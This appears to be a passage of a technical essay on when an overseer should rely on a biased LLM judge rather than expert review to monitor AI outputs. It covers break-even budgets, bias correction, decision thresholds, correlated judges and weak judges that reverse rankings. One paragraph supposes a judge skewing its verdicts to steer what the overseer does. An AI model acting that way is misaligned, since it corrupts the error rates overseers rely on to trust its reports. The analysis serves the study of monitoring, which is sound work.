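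Johndrow, Mattingly and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal approximating Markov chains for Bayesian inference*, prove a bound on the mean squared error itself. They assume that one exact step from any two starting points leads to distributions less than 1 − α apart, and that the approximate step differs from the exact one by less than ε. If the chain starts from its own long-run distribution and averages a quantity that lies between −1 and 1 over n steps, its mean squared error is at most

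4ε²/α² + 2S(n)

where S(n) is roughly 2/(αn) for long chains. The first term corresponds to the judge's b², and the second to its random error. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 0.04, and the second falls to about the same size after 10,000 steps. Beyond that, more steps reduce the bound only slightly, while a smaller ε could reduce it a lot.

Johndrow and colleagues then searched numerically for the ε that minimises the worst-case error at each computing budget. They tried four assumed relationships between ε and speed, each of which made the roughest approximation a hundred times faster than the exact algorithm. They describe these conditions as quite favourable to approximation. The best ε was above zero over a wide range of budgets, and it fell as the budget grew. They also note that if changing ε takes no extra computing time, an algorithm that gradually lowers it will do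 better than one that keeps it fixed.

In a test on 2.2 million pairs of records from a German cancer registry, the time the exact algorithm needed to outperform the approximate ones depended heavily on what the researchers measured. When they estimated how the model's parameters vary together, chains that used a fifth of the data or less did best for up to 5,000 seconds, and the exact algorithm did best only after more than 9,000. When they used a statistic that compares whole distributions, the exact algorithm did best after less than 1,000 seconds.

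Guarantees about bias also depend on assumptions that may fail. *Efficient MCMC Sampling with Expensive-to-Compute and Irregular Likelihoods* (2025) includes the austerity method in its comparison because the method finds plausible values quickly, but notes that the method's test assumes batch averages are normally distributed. Korattikara and colleagues, who developed the method, warn that it behaves erratically when this assumption fails, for example when there are extreme outliers.

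### How a judge differs from a chain in its burn-in

In the anchoring model of Lieder and colleagues, an agent takes more steps when each one uses fewer resources, and the extra steps reduce its bias. Cheaper calls to an LLM judge also let an overseer make more of them, but the extra calls only make the estimate more precise and leave its bias unchanged.

Approximate MCMC is a closer match because its bias, for a fixed ε, does not shrink as the chain runs. But a statistician can lower ε to get as close to the exact algorithm as time allows, whereas an LLM judge has no setting that makes it as accurate as an expert. An overseer can buy a better judge or rewrite its instructions, but neither is guaranteed to reduce the bias.

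### The argument for substitution

The argument for using the judge below the break-even budget has four premises:

1. The overseer can measure error and cost on the same scale.
2. The overseer knows the size of the judge's bias, or at least a limit on it.
3. The bias stays the same across cases.
4. The expert is unbiased.

If the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of output, an average bias measured on one set of cases may not hold for another. If the experts are also biased, their error stops falling at some point as the budget grows, and the break-even budget rises or disappears.

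The formula compares two errors at the same budget, but nobody needs to spend $1,467 on the judge. For $20, the judge can check 1,000 outputs, which gives a mean squared error of 13.4. Spending the other $1,447 would lower the error only to 12.3. An overseer would need 67 expert reviews, costing about $1,340, to match the $20 estimate. Whether a more accurate estimate is worth the extra money depends on how much the overseer values accuracy, so error and cost need a shared scale.

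*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models such choices in a general form, with a decision-maker who chooses an algorithm and whose utility depends on both the payoff and the cost of the computation. We can do the same in the worked example by putting a price on error. Suppose the overseer would pay $100 to reduce the mean squared error by one squared point and can choose how much to spend. With experts, the best plan is to buy 67 reviews, which brings the total cost of spending and error to about $2,680. That total falls to about $1,320 under the best plan with the judge, which spends about $48.

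The expert plan becomes better when a squared point is worth more than about $446. At that value, the overseer would buy about 142 reviews, nearly twice the 73 at the break-even budget. The judge remains the better choice beyond the break-even budget because the overseer keeps the money it does not spend on checks.

Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2024), in *Principles of frugal inference and control*, find a similar switch in agents that are penalized for every bit of information in their beliefs. Such an agent uses exact inference when the penalty per bit is low or the penalty for missing the target is high, and otherwise leaves some uncertainty unresolved. However, their agent knows all its penalties exactly, and they assume that these penalties change slowly, whereas an overseer knows what each check costs but usually doesn't know the judge's bias.

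### Known bias and unknown bias

If the overseer knew that the judge's rate was 3.5 points too high, it could subtract 3.5 from 13.5 and get the right answer. Lee and colleagues use a more general correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which works at any true rate. In the example, it subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate and divides by the judge's score of 0.85: (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. If the error rates were known exactly, the corrected estimate would be unbiased and would beat the expert's at every budget. At $2,000, its standard error would be 0.13 points, compared with 3.0 for the expert's.

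So the break-even formula matters only when the overseer doesn't know the bias well enough to subtract it. In that case, b² becomes an expected value, averaged over the biases that the overseer considers possible. This expected value equals the square of the average bias plus the variance around that average. The overseer can subtract the average, which leaves only the variance. If we call it τ², the formula becomes

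B* = (σ²C − s²c)/τ²

| Uncertainty about the bias, τ (points) | Break-even budget | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,977 | 899 |
| 2 | $4,494 | 225 |
| 3.5 | $1,467 | 73 |
| 5 | $719 | 36 |

A judge with a large but well-understood bias can therefore be more useful than one with a small average bias that nobody has measured precisely.

These are beliefs, and they can be wrong. Halpern and Pass's framework allows an agent to have false beliefs about how good an algorithm's output is. Suppose an overseer with $10,000 to spend believes that the judge has no bias on average, give or take one point. It would choose the judge and expect a mean squared error of about 1, against 1.8 for the expert. If the judge's actual bias is 3.5 points, its error is 12.3, nearly seven times the expert's, even though the choice was reasonable given the overseer's beliefs.

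### What it costs to measure the bias

We can measure the bias directly by having an expert review outputs that the judge has already checked. We score each output +1 if the judge raised a false alarm, −1 if it missed a bad output, and 0 if the judge and expert agree. The bias is the average score. In the example, false alarms make up 4.5% of all outputs and misses 1%, so the bias is 0.045 − 0.01 = 0.035. The variance of the scores is 0.055 − 0.035², or 0.0538.

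The overseer needs about 540 reviews (0.0538/0.01²) to estimate the bias with a standard error of one percentage point. These would cost about $10,800, more than five times the budget.

With its $2,000, the overseer could buy 100 reviews and measure the bias with a standard error of 2.3 points. A typical result would be 3.5 points, with a margin of error from −1 to 8, so the overseer could not even rule out that the judge is unbiased. Ruling that out would usually take about 170 reviews, or $3,400. An overseer near the break-even budget therefore cannot afford enough reviews to find out whether its budget is above or below break-even.

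### The regress

An overseer with 540 expert verdicts could also use them to estimate the rate of bad outputs directly, without the judge, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The overseer wanted the judge because it could not afford many expert reviews, but it needs many expert reviews to know whether the judge is good enough.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether human annotators, if available, should estimate the rate directly instead of correcting the judge. In their analysis, the answer depends on the judge and the task. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make correction the better use of human verdicts. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The judge in the worked example would be too, though the gain is modest. Using the 540 verdicts to correct the judge would give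 a standard error of about 1.0 points, compared with 1.3 from the verdicts alone.

Research on approximate methods also depends on a reference that is hard to obtain. To measure the error of their fast chains, Korattikara and colleagues first ran the exact algorithm for 100,000 samples in the sound experiment, and Johndrow and colleagues treated 4,000 samples from an exact run as the truth. Amin and colleagues could show that an LLM matched three to five human answers only because they had at least 50 human answers for every comment. These researchers produced their references once to learn how a method behaves, and others can use the findings without producing the references again.

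Statisticians can write down a sampling algorithm's target as a formula and test the algorithm's output against it. *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) does this for austerity MCMC, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.2. An overseer has no formula for what an expert would decide and can only find out by paying for verdicts.

### How prior experience can stop it

The simplest way to lower the cost of measuring a judge's bias is to measure it once and reuse the result. If a team spends $10,800 on 540 reviews and then uses the same judge to evaluate twelve versions of its model, the measurement costs $900 per version. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on later versions as on the first.

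Audits of similar judges can also help correct a new judge's bias. Suppose the overseer has never measured this judge but has carefully audited five others that did the same kind of work, and their flag rates were too high by 0.5, 2, 3, 4.5 and 6 percentage points. If the new judge comes from the same population, the overseer can subtract the average, 3.2 points, from its flag rate of 13.5% and report 10.3%. The spread among the five judges leaves a τ of about 2.3 points, which raises the break-even budget to about $3,270. At $2,000, the expected mean squared error is now 5.5 for the judge and 9.0 for the expert, so the earlier audits make the judge the better choice without any new expert reviews.

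It is hard to tell which judges are similar, and price is a poor guide. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared four language models that predicted students' response times on a learning platform, using 20,000 predictions to estimate each model's bias and variability. GPT-o3-mini cost about 78 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but was no better on either measure. Few overseers could afford to repeat this with new expert verdicts, since 20,000 would cost $400,000 at the prices in the example.

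An overseer who cannot estimate the judge's average bias may still be able to bound its error rates. Suppose experience suggests that judges of this kind flag 2% to 8% of good outputs and at least 80% of bad ones. If the judge flags 13.5% of all outputs, then between 6.0% and 14.7% of them must be bad. That range is somewhat narrower than the 4% to 16% the overseer would get from a hundred expert reviews, and using the judge costs about $200.

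*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops this idea into a statistical method that estimates the rate of bad outputs and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within set limits. Limits that are too wide hardly help, and limits too tight to include the true values add bias. The basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. But the limits in its standard procedure come from expert verdicts on the same task, so this result doesn't show how well limits based on earlier judges would work.

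Limits that are too tight are also hard to detect. If the overseer knew that the judge caught 90% of bad outputs but wrongly believed that it raised false alarms on only 1% to 2% of good ones, the overseer would conclude that 13.1% to 14.0% of outputs were bad. More calls to the judge would not reveal the mistake. Even a hundred expert reviews would often fail to reveal it, because an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 3 points is compatible with a true rate of 13% or 14%.

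## When a monitor's bias changes a decision

The break-even budget comes from comparing how far two estimates fall from the truth, but an overseer usually wants an estimate to decide what to do. A biased estimate does no harm if it leads to the same action as the true value.

Suppose the overseer will suspend the service if more than 15% of its outputs are bad. The true rate is 10%, so the service should keep running. The judge's estimate is 13.5%, which is too high but still below the limit, and its random error of 0.11 points is far too small to push it over. A sample of 100 expert reviews gives the right rate on average, but about one sample in 25 contains 16 or more bad outputs and would lead the overseer to suspend the service wrongly. At $2,000, the judge is therefore better for making this decision, even though its estimate is less accurate.

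With a limit of 12%, the judge's bias carries its estimate over the line, and the overseer wrongly suspends the service every time.

| Suspend if the estimate exceeds | Chance of a wrong decision, 100 expert reviews | Chance of a wrong decision, 100,000 judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | nearly 100% |
| 15% | 4% | nearly 0% |
| 20% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |

At the 12% limit, the judge would lead to the right decision more often with less data. If it checked only 100 outputs, random error would bring its estimate down to 12% or lower about 40% of the time, and the overseer would then make the right decision by luck. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, shows that this holds generally for yes-or-no decisions: reducing the variance reduces errors when the average estimate is on the correct side of the threshold, however large the bias, and increases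 errors when it is on the wrong side.

Friedman's simulations estimated the probability of an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the most similar past cases. Averaging more cases reduces variance but adds bias, because the extra cases are less similar. With 12,800 past cases, the probability estimates were most accurate when the method averaged 17 of them, but its yes-or-no classifications were most accurate when it averaged 7,953. The two outcomes were equally common, so the bias pulled estimates towards the classification threshold of 50% but not past it. When one outcome made up three quarters of the cases, the bias pulled many estimates across the threshold, and the error rate was 10.5% instead of 1.3%.

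### Yes-or-no predictions from 16 samples

Lieder and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind alongside their anchoring model. An agent predicted yes-or-no events by drawing 16 samples from a biased belief about how likely each event was. The number of correct predictions stayed near its maximum over a wide range of biases, especially when the events were highly predictable.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. In it, the agent predicts the more common outcome among its samples and guesses if they split eight to eight. The bias makes the more likely outcome seem less likely than it is.

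| Bias (points) | Correct predictions when the likelier outcome has an 80% chance | Correct predictions when it has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 84.8% |

A bias of 20 points turns a 95% chance into 75%, which is still far from 50%, so the agent loses less than two points of accuracy. The same bias turns an 80% chance into 60%, which is close enough to 50% that the majority of 16 samples is fairly often wrong, and the agent loses more than twelve points. With unlimited samples, the agent would lose no accuracy in the 80% case until the bias reached 30 points, beyond which it would get most of its predictions wrong.

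In these simulations, the threshold is 50% because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The two are seldom equally bad for an overseer who decides whether to release an output.

### What each decision costs

Suppose releasing a bad output costs $100 and blocking a good one costs $5. If an output has probability p of being bad, releasing it costs 100p on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − p). Blocking is better when p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. Friedman's general rule sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss.

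In the worked example, 10% of outputs are bad, so an overseer without any check should block all of them. The judge improves on this considerably:

| Cost per output | Misses | Good outputs blocked | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything unchecked | $10.00 | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Block everything unchecked | $0 | $4.50 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Follow the judge | $1.00 | $0.225 | $0.02 | about $1.25 |
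| Expert review of everything | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Expert review makes no mistakes here, but it costs twice as much as the worst of the other policies. If a miss costs L, following the judge costs 0.01L + $0.245 per output. That exceeds the $20 cost of expert review only when L is above about $1,975, nearly twenty times the figure in the example.

Even then, having experts review everything would not be the cheapest option, because blocking everything still costs $4.50. Blocking everything becomes cheaper than following the judge once a miss costs more than about $425. Reviewing everything can be the cheapest of the four options only if blocking a good output also costs more than about $22. A cost that high may be realistic, since blocking everything amounts to closing the service, and its users might lose more than $5 per output. An overseer could also have experts review only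 the flagged outputs, which costs less than reviewing them all.

The 4.8% threshold is above the share of passed outputs that are bad (1.2%) and below the share of flagged outputs that are bad (two thirds), so the overseer should follow the judge's verdict either way. Doing this safely requires knowing much less about the judge than estimating the rate well does. If the judge kept its false-alarm rate of 5%, it could miss up to 42% of bad outputs before the overseer would do better to block the outputs it passed.

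This is also cheaper to check. The overseer could not establish with $2,000 whether the judge's flag rate was biased. But if experts review 100 outputs that the judge passed and find at most one bad one, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.8% of passed outputs are bad. With the judge in the example, experts would find at most one bad output about two times in three.

When a judge reports a probability instead of a verdict, its bias matters most for outputs near the blocking threshold of 4.8%. Suppose the judge overstates every probability by 3.5 points. An output with a 40% chance of being bad gets 43.5%, and the overseer correctly blocks it. An output with a 3% chance gets 6.5%, and the overseer blocks it by mistake. Blocking it costs $4.85 on average and releasing it would have cost $3.00, so the mistake costs $1.85. In general, a wrong decision costs $105 times the distance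 between the true probability and the threshold. A small bias therefore causes only cheap mistakes, though it may cause many of them if many outputs have probabilities close to the threshold.

### Discrimination and threshold

A judge can make many mistakes because it cannot distinguish good outputs from bad ones, or because it can but sets its threshold for accepting them too high or too low. Signal detection theory treats the ability to distinguish outputs and the placement of the threshold as separate properties.

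In a simple model, the judge gives every output a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The scores of good outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of bad outputs follow a bell curve of the same width around a higher average, d, which measures how well the judge distinguishes bad outputs from good ones. If d is zero, the curves coincide and the score carries no information. Moving the threshold does not change d. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

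For the judge in the example, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% imply a d of 2.93 and a threshold of 1.64. We can keep d fixed and compare other thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outputs flagged | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 (no bias in the rate) | 81.3% | 97.9% | 10.0% | $1.98 |
| 1.64 (worked example) | 90.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% | $1.25 |
| 1.19 (lowest cost) | 95.9% | 88.3% | 20.1% | $0.96 |

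The threshold that makes the best decisions flags twice as many outputs as are actually bad. Its flag rate overestimates the true rate by 10.1 points, nearly three times the original judge's bias. The threshold that makes the flag rate unbiased costs about twice as much per output as the best one, because it misses more bad outputs and misses are expensive. Tuning the judge until its flag rate matches the experts' rate may therefore make decisions worse. A team that also needs the true rate can correct the flag rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula without changing the threshold.

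Suppose an update makes the judge more lenient by lowering every score by half a unit. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to 78%, and its cost per output rises from $1.25 to about $2.26. If the overseer also lowers the threshold by half a unit, every verdict is the same as before the update. This requires access to the scores. If the judge returns only "flag" or "pass", the overseer has to reword the judge's instructions and see whether its verdicts change.

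Resetting the threshold cannot improve discrimination. If d were 1.5, the judge would cost about $2.88 per output even at its best threshold, more than twice what the original judge costs at a threshold that isn't ideal. Its accuracy would at best match the weaker of the two results that Luo and Gao reported.

The overseer also has to know how far to move the threshold. In the simulation where one outcome made up three quarters of the cases, Friedman subtracted 25 points from every estimated probability and readjusted the number of cases averaged. The error rate fell from 10.5% to 1.6%. In another simulation, the best correction was only 2.5 to 5 points, and subtracting 25 points was worse than making no correction. Friedman recommends choosing the correction by testing it on cases with known outcomes, so an overseer would have to pay for more expert verdicts.

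### When a biased adviser is worth more than a neutral one

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that bias can be a reason to choose an adviser, as well as something to tolerate or correct. He showed that under some conditions a rational decision-maker should prefer advice that leans towards what they already favour. He did not assume that biased advice costs less or has any value in itself.

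*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) explains the reasoning with a model in which a news outlet sees detailed evidence but publishes only one of two reports, depending on whether the evidence passes a threshold. A report is useful to a reader only if it can change what the reader does. A reader whose action depends on which report appears has in effect delegated the decision to the outlet, and should want the outlet to use the same threshold the reader would apply to the full evidence. Someone who would act only on strong evidence is therefore best served by an outlet that requires strong evidence before publishing the report that prompts action, even if that outlet looks biased to other readers.

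Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a policy, which a neutral adviser's recommendation could not do. Myers applies the argument to three historical foreign policy decisions.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 7% of outputs when 10% of outputs are bad. One is even-handed, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 93%. The other is lenient, with a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it misses most bad outputs but almost never flags a good one.

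About 60% of the outputs that the even-handed judge flags are bad, compared with 97% for the lenient judge. Suppose the overseer will take a drastic action, such as suspending a customer's account, only when at least 80% certain that the output is bad. The overseer will then act on a flag from the lenient judge but not on one from the even-handed judge, whose reports therefore never change the decision.

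The threshold is 80% if a wrong suspension costs four times as much as a miss, for instance $400 against $100. The table shows what each judge is worth, before subtracting its price, to this overseer and to the earlier one, who loses only $5 by blocking a good output. Each overseer ignores a judge whose verdict would not change the best action.

| Cost per output | No judge | Even-handed judge | Lenient judge |
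|---|---|---|---|
| Acts above 4.8% certainty | $4.50 (blocks everything) | $1.02 | $4.50 |
| Acts above 80% certainty | $10.00 (never acts) | $10.00 | $7.26 |

The lenient judge is no use to the earlier overseer, because about 7% of the outputs the judge passes are bad, which is still above 4.8%. Each judge is useful to only one of the two overseers, although both judges are wrong equally often. You therefore can't tell much from an error rate alone about which judge to choose. Of these two, the lenient judge is the better choice whenever a false alarm does more harm than a miss.

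### The conditions for Calvert's argument

Calvert's argument depends on the adviser's report leaving out much of what the adviser knows. If the overseer could see the even-handed judge's scores, and they followed the bell curves above, the lenient judge would have no advantage. On those curves, the even-handed judge discriminates better, with a d of 2.95 against 2.59. An overseer who needs 80% certainty could raise that judge's threshold and reduce the cost to about $5.25 per output, compared with $7.26 for the lenient judge. The argument is therefore a reason to choose a biased judge only if the threshold is fixed. If the overseer can move the threshold, it is a reason to set it away from neutral.

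How the bias arises also matters. Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish filtering, where an outlet condenses or selects from what it knows, from distortion, where it reports something other than what it found. The lenient judge filters, because it flags only the clearest cases. Randomly discarding two thirds of the even-handed judge's flags would be distortion. Its sensitivity would fall to 31%, the same as the lenient judge's, but still only 60% of its flags would be correct. The overseer who needs 80% certainty would gain nothing, and every other overseer would lose information. This kind of distortion can never help someone who uses the report rationally.

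Some distortions, such as adding the same amount to every score, are harmless, but only if the overseer knows about them. An overseer who mistook the lenient judge for an even-handed one would treat its passes as nearly safe, even though 7% of them are bad.

Gentzkow and colleagues also distinguish people whose preferences make them lean one way from people whose beliefs do. If the lean comes from a mistaken belief, an adviser with the same lean helps the person keep making the same mistake. Suppose the overseer who loses $5 on each good output blocked believes that only one output in 500 is bad. The overseer would then think that a flag from the even-handed judge means a 2.6% chance that the output is bad, which is too low to act on, and that a flag from the lenient judge means a 38% chance. The overseer would therefore choose the lenient judge and follow it. Since 10% of outputs are actually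 bad, this would cost about $6.90 per output, nearly seven times as much as following the even-handed judge.

### Combining several biased judges

The best bias can also point in the opposite direction. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers*, study someone who combines several sources to decide whether an event has happened. They hold each source's overall error rate fixed, treat the two kinds of mistake as equally serious and assume that the sources err independently. They prove that, under mild conditions, the best sources are fully biased against the more likely outcome. In the worked example, these are judges that never miss a bad output and make all their mistakes by flagging good ones.

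A strict judge with an error rate of 7% wrongly flags 7.8% of good outputs. If the overseer treats an output as bad only when two strict judges flag it, the pair is wrong on 0.5% of outputs. The lowest error rate is 1.8% for two even-handed judges and 4.9% for two lenient ones. Strict judges combine well because an output that either one passes is good, and independent judges rarely flag the same good output by mistake.

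A strict pair could work even for the overseer who needs 80% certainty. When both judges flag an output, there is a 95% chance that it is bad. Following the pair would cost about $2.18 per output, much less than following one lenient judge.

The calculation depends heavily on the judges' independence. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz assume independence because their decision-maker does not know how the sources are connected. LLM judges often share mistakes, as the panel of nine did. If two strict judges raised the same false alarms, the second flag would add no information, and the chance that a doubly flagged output was bad would be 59%. An overseer who assumed independence would put that chance at 95% and act.

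### Advisers who shade their reports

The judges in these examples have fixed error rates and no interest in what the overseer does. A human adviser may care about the outcome and choose what to report accordingly.

In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader picks a point on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants it to match an unknown state of the world. The leader has one piece of evidence and can ask advisers who have their own, but each adviser wants the choice to be higher or lower than the leader does by a known amount. An adviser tells the truth only if lying would move the choice too far. With one well-informed adviser, a change in the report moves the leader's choice by 0.25. An adviser who wants it 0.05 higher reports honestly, because a false report would overshoot the adviser's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it. An adviser who wants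 it 0.15 higher would always claim to have seen evidence for a higher value, so the leader learns nothing from the report.

An adviser reports honestly only if its bias is no more than half the distance that its report moves the choice, so the limit here is 0.125. If a second, equally well-informed adviser also reports honestly, each report moves the choice by only 0.20, and the limit falls to 0.10. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be honest alone but not alongside the second adviser. Migrow and colleagues conclude that a leader may do better to drop a less biased but less informed adviser to keep a better-informed one honest. If the better-informed adviser's bias grows further, the leader should switch back to the less biased one. This limits Calvert's argument, because a strategic adviser with a large enough bias conveys no information, surprising or otherwise.

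*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) considers an adviser who can hide evidence but not falsify it. The adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts, and finding evidence takes effort. If effort were fixed, the decision-maker would do best with a like-minded adviser, since any other would sometimes withhold evidence against their own opinion. But when advisers choose their own effort, those who disagree with the decision-maker have two reasons to work harder. They expect the evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and they know that if they report nothing, the decision-maker will suspect them of hiding something.

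Che and Kartik find that the best adviser disagrees at least a little with the decision-maker. A slight difference of opinion causes almost no withholding of evidence but gives the adviser a noticeable reason to look for it. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's opinion but has slightly different preferences has no such reason, because they do not expect the evidence to change the decision in a direction they favour. The benefit of disagreement shrinks if the decision-maker lets the adviser decide, since the adviser then has nobody to persuade.

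Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) reach a related result without persuasion in *Optimally Biased Expertise*. They give the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Suppose the president is 80% sure that one of them is right, and that finding out for certain would take effort equal to 0.3 of the value of a correct choice. A minister who agrees with the president expects to gain only 0.2 by investigating, so he doesn't. An undecided minister expects to gain 0.5, so he investigates and chooses correctly. The president prefers the undecided minister because the effort of investigating falls on the minister.

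In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the minister also chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and one who disagrees with the president may look for the wrong kind from the president's point of view. The best minister therefore leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. They find that it makes no difference whether the minister decides or only advises. It does in Che and Kartik's model, but Ilinov and colleagues suspect this is because advisers there can choose only how hard to look. A disagreeing adviser who could also choose the kind of evidence would probably look for different evidence, rather than more evidence, to be persuasive.

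These results about effort apply more naturally to human reviewers than to an LLM judge that reads every output for two cents. An expert who is already confident that the service works well may skim. If a judge did skew its verdicts to get a particular outcome, its sensitivity and specificity would depend on what the overseer did with its flags. The overseer then couldn't rely on error rates measured when nothing depended on the verdicts, and the cost comparison above would not hold.

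## Bias that depends on what is being judged

The break-even formula assumes that the judge's bias is constant, but the bias often varies with the kind of output, the system that produced it and the share of bad outputs in the stream. When it varies, comparisons between systems can be wrong, whereas a constant bias could distort every system's estimated rate of bad outputs without changing which system looks better.

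Suppose version A of the service produces 10% bad outputs and version B produces 8%. If experts review 100 outputs from each version, their estimate of the difference is centered on the true value of 2 points, with a standard error of 4.0 points.

A judge with a constant bias of +3.5 points would report 13.5% for A and 11.5% for B, overstating both rates but preserving the true 2-point difference between them.

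Suppose the judge tends to mark down B's writing style, so that the judge raises false alarms on 8% of B's good outputs but only 5% of A's. The judge then flags 14.6% of B's outputs and 13.5% of A's, so B looks worse even though it is better. With 100,000 checks of each version, this gap is almost seven standard errors wide, so the overseer would have no reason to doubt it from the judge's figures alone.

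| | Single rate | Comparison of two systems | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Scattered around the truth; more checks help | Scattered around the true difference; more checks help | Jumps around the true trend; more checks help |
| Constant bias | Off by the bias | Correct | Wrong level, correct changes |
| Case-dependent bias | Off by the average bias over those cases | Off by the difference between the two biases, and sometimes reversed | Can show a change that did not happen or hide one that did |

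### Fixed error rates still give a varying bias

A judge's bias can vary even if its sensitivity and specificity never do. Let θ be the true share of bad outputs. The judge in the worked example wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs and misses 10% of the bad ones, so its bias is

0.05(1 − θ) − 0.10θ = 0.05 − 0.15θ

Lee and colleagues derive the general form of this expression, which is constant only if the judge makes no mistakes. The judge's rate is too high when bad outputs are rare, because there are many good outputs to flag by mistake and few bad ones to miss, and too low when bad outputs are common.

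| True rate of bad outputs | Judge's flag rate | Bias (points) | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | +4.9 | $84 |
| 5% | 9.3% | +4.3 | $525 |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 | $1,467 |
| 20% | 22.0% | +2.0 | $7,990 |
| One third | 33.3% | 0 | None: the judge is better at any budget |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 | $7,990 |

The break-even budget therefore depends on the rate the overseer is trying to estimate. At a true rate of 1%, four expert reviews are about as good as any number of checks by the judge. The reviews will usually find no bad outputs and give an estimate of 0%, which is much closer to 1% than the judge's 5.9%. At this rate, also, only 15% of the judge's flags are correct, compared with two thirds when 10% of outputs are bad.

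If an overseer corrected for the monitor's bias on the original stream by subtracting 3.5 points from its flag rate, the same correction would give wrong estimates on other streams. A stream with 1% bad outputs would appear to have 2.4%, and one with 40% would appear to have 35.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this by using the monitor's two error rates instead of its bias, but it works only if those error rates are the same on the new stream.

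Fixed error rates do much less harm to comparisons, because they shrink differences but never reverse them. The judge's scores show 85% of any true difference, so A would measure 13.5% and B 11.8%, a gap of 1.7 points instead of 2. The overseer would have to spend about $363,000 per version before experts compared A and B more accurately than the judge. If the false-alarm rate on B's good outputs is 8% instead of 5%, that figure drops to about $3,500.

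Measured trends shrink in the same way, and relative changes shrink even more. If the true rate fell from 10% to 4%, the judge's rate would fall from 13.5% to 8.4%, so the overseer would see a 38% drop instead of the real 60%.

### Error rates that differ between systems

Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one system to another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and two other models judged their answers. In biology, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but both judges rated it lower, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with confidence intervals that clearly excluded zero.

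Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. On the scale where 1 is a perfect check and 0 is an uninformative one, the first judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The second scored 0.53 and 0.18.

In maths, the two models were almost equally accurate, but both judges rated Gemma 3 lower, by 4.6 and 3.8 points. Fiedler chose the two subjects for contrast, and other subjects showed similar patterns that varied more in severity, so the biology result is a possible outcome but not necessarily a typical one.

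This is a problem for an overseer who plans to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Correcting the judge's rate for version B with error rates measured on version A would give 11.2%, when B's true rate is 8%. The correction divides any mismatch by the judge's score, so a score of 0.85 would enlarge it slightly and a score of 0.1 would enlarge it tenfold. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

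To distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 8%, experts would have to review roughly 600 outputs from each version, at a total cost of about $24,000. Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's scores on the two systems before sharing a correction, but warns that similar scores are not enough to show that sharing is safe. In maths, the scores were statistically compatible with being equal, yet the shared correction roughly doubled one of the false gaps.

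### When the judge is weaker than the systems it ranks

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weak judge can exactly reverse the order of the systems it ranks. Their proof covers questions with two possible answers. The judge answers each question itself and marks a system right if the system gives the same answer. They also assume that every system is right whenever the judge is, and on some other questions too.

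Suppose the judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Every system also gets those 80 right and receives credit for them. On the other 20, the judge's own answer is wrong, so a system receives credit only if it makes the same mistake. A system that makes 5 mistakes gets credit for those 5 and scores 85. A system that makes 15 mistakes scores 95. In general,

measured accuracy = judge's accuracy + 1 − true accuracy

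so a better system always gets a lower score. The judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of each system's answers, but it catches none of their mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

Real evaluations rarely meet these conditions in full. If a question has four possible answers, the judge and the system can make different mistakes, and the judge then correctly marks the system wrong. The proof also doesn't cover a judge that has an answer key or can check an answer without having to produce it. But the assumption about strictly better systems is more realistic than it looks. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the better of two image or text classifiers was usually right when the worse one was.

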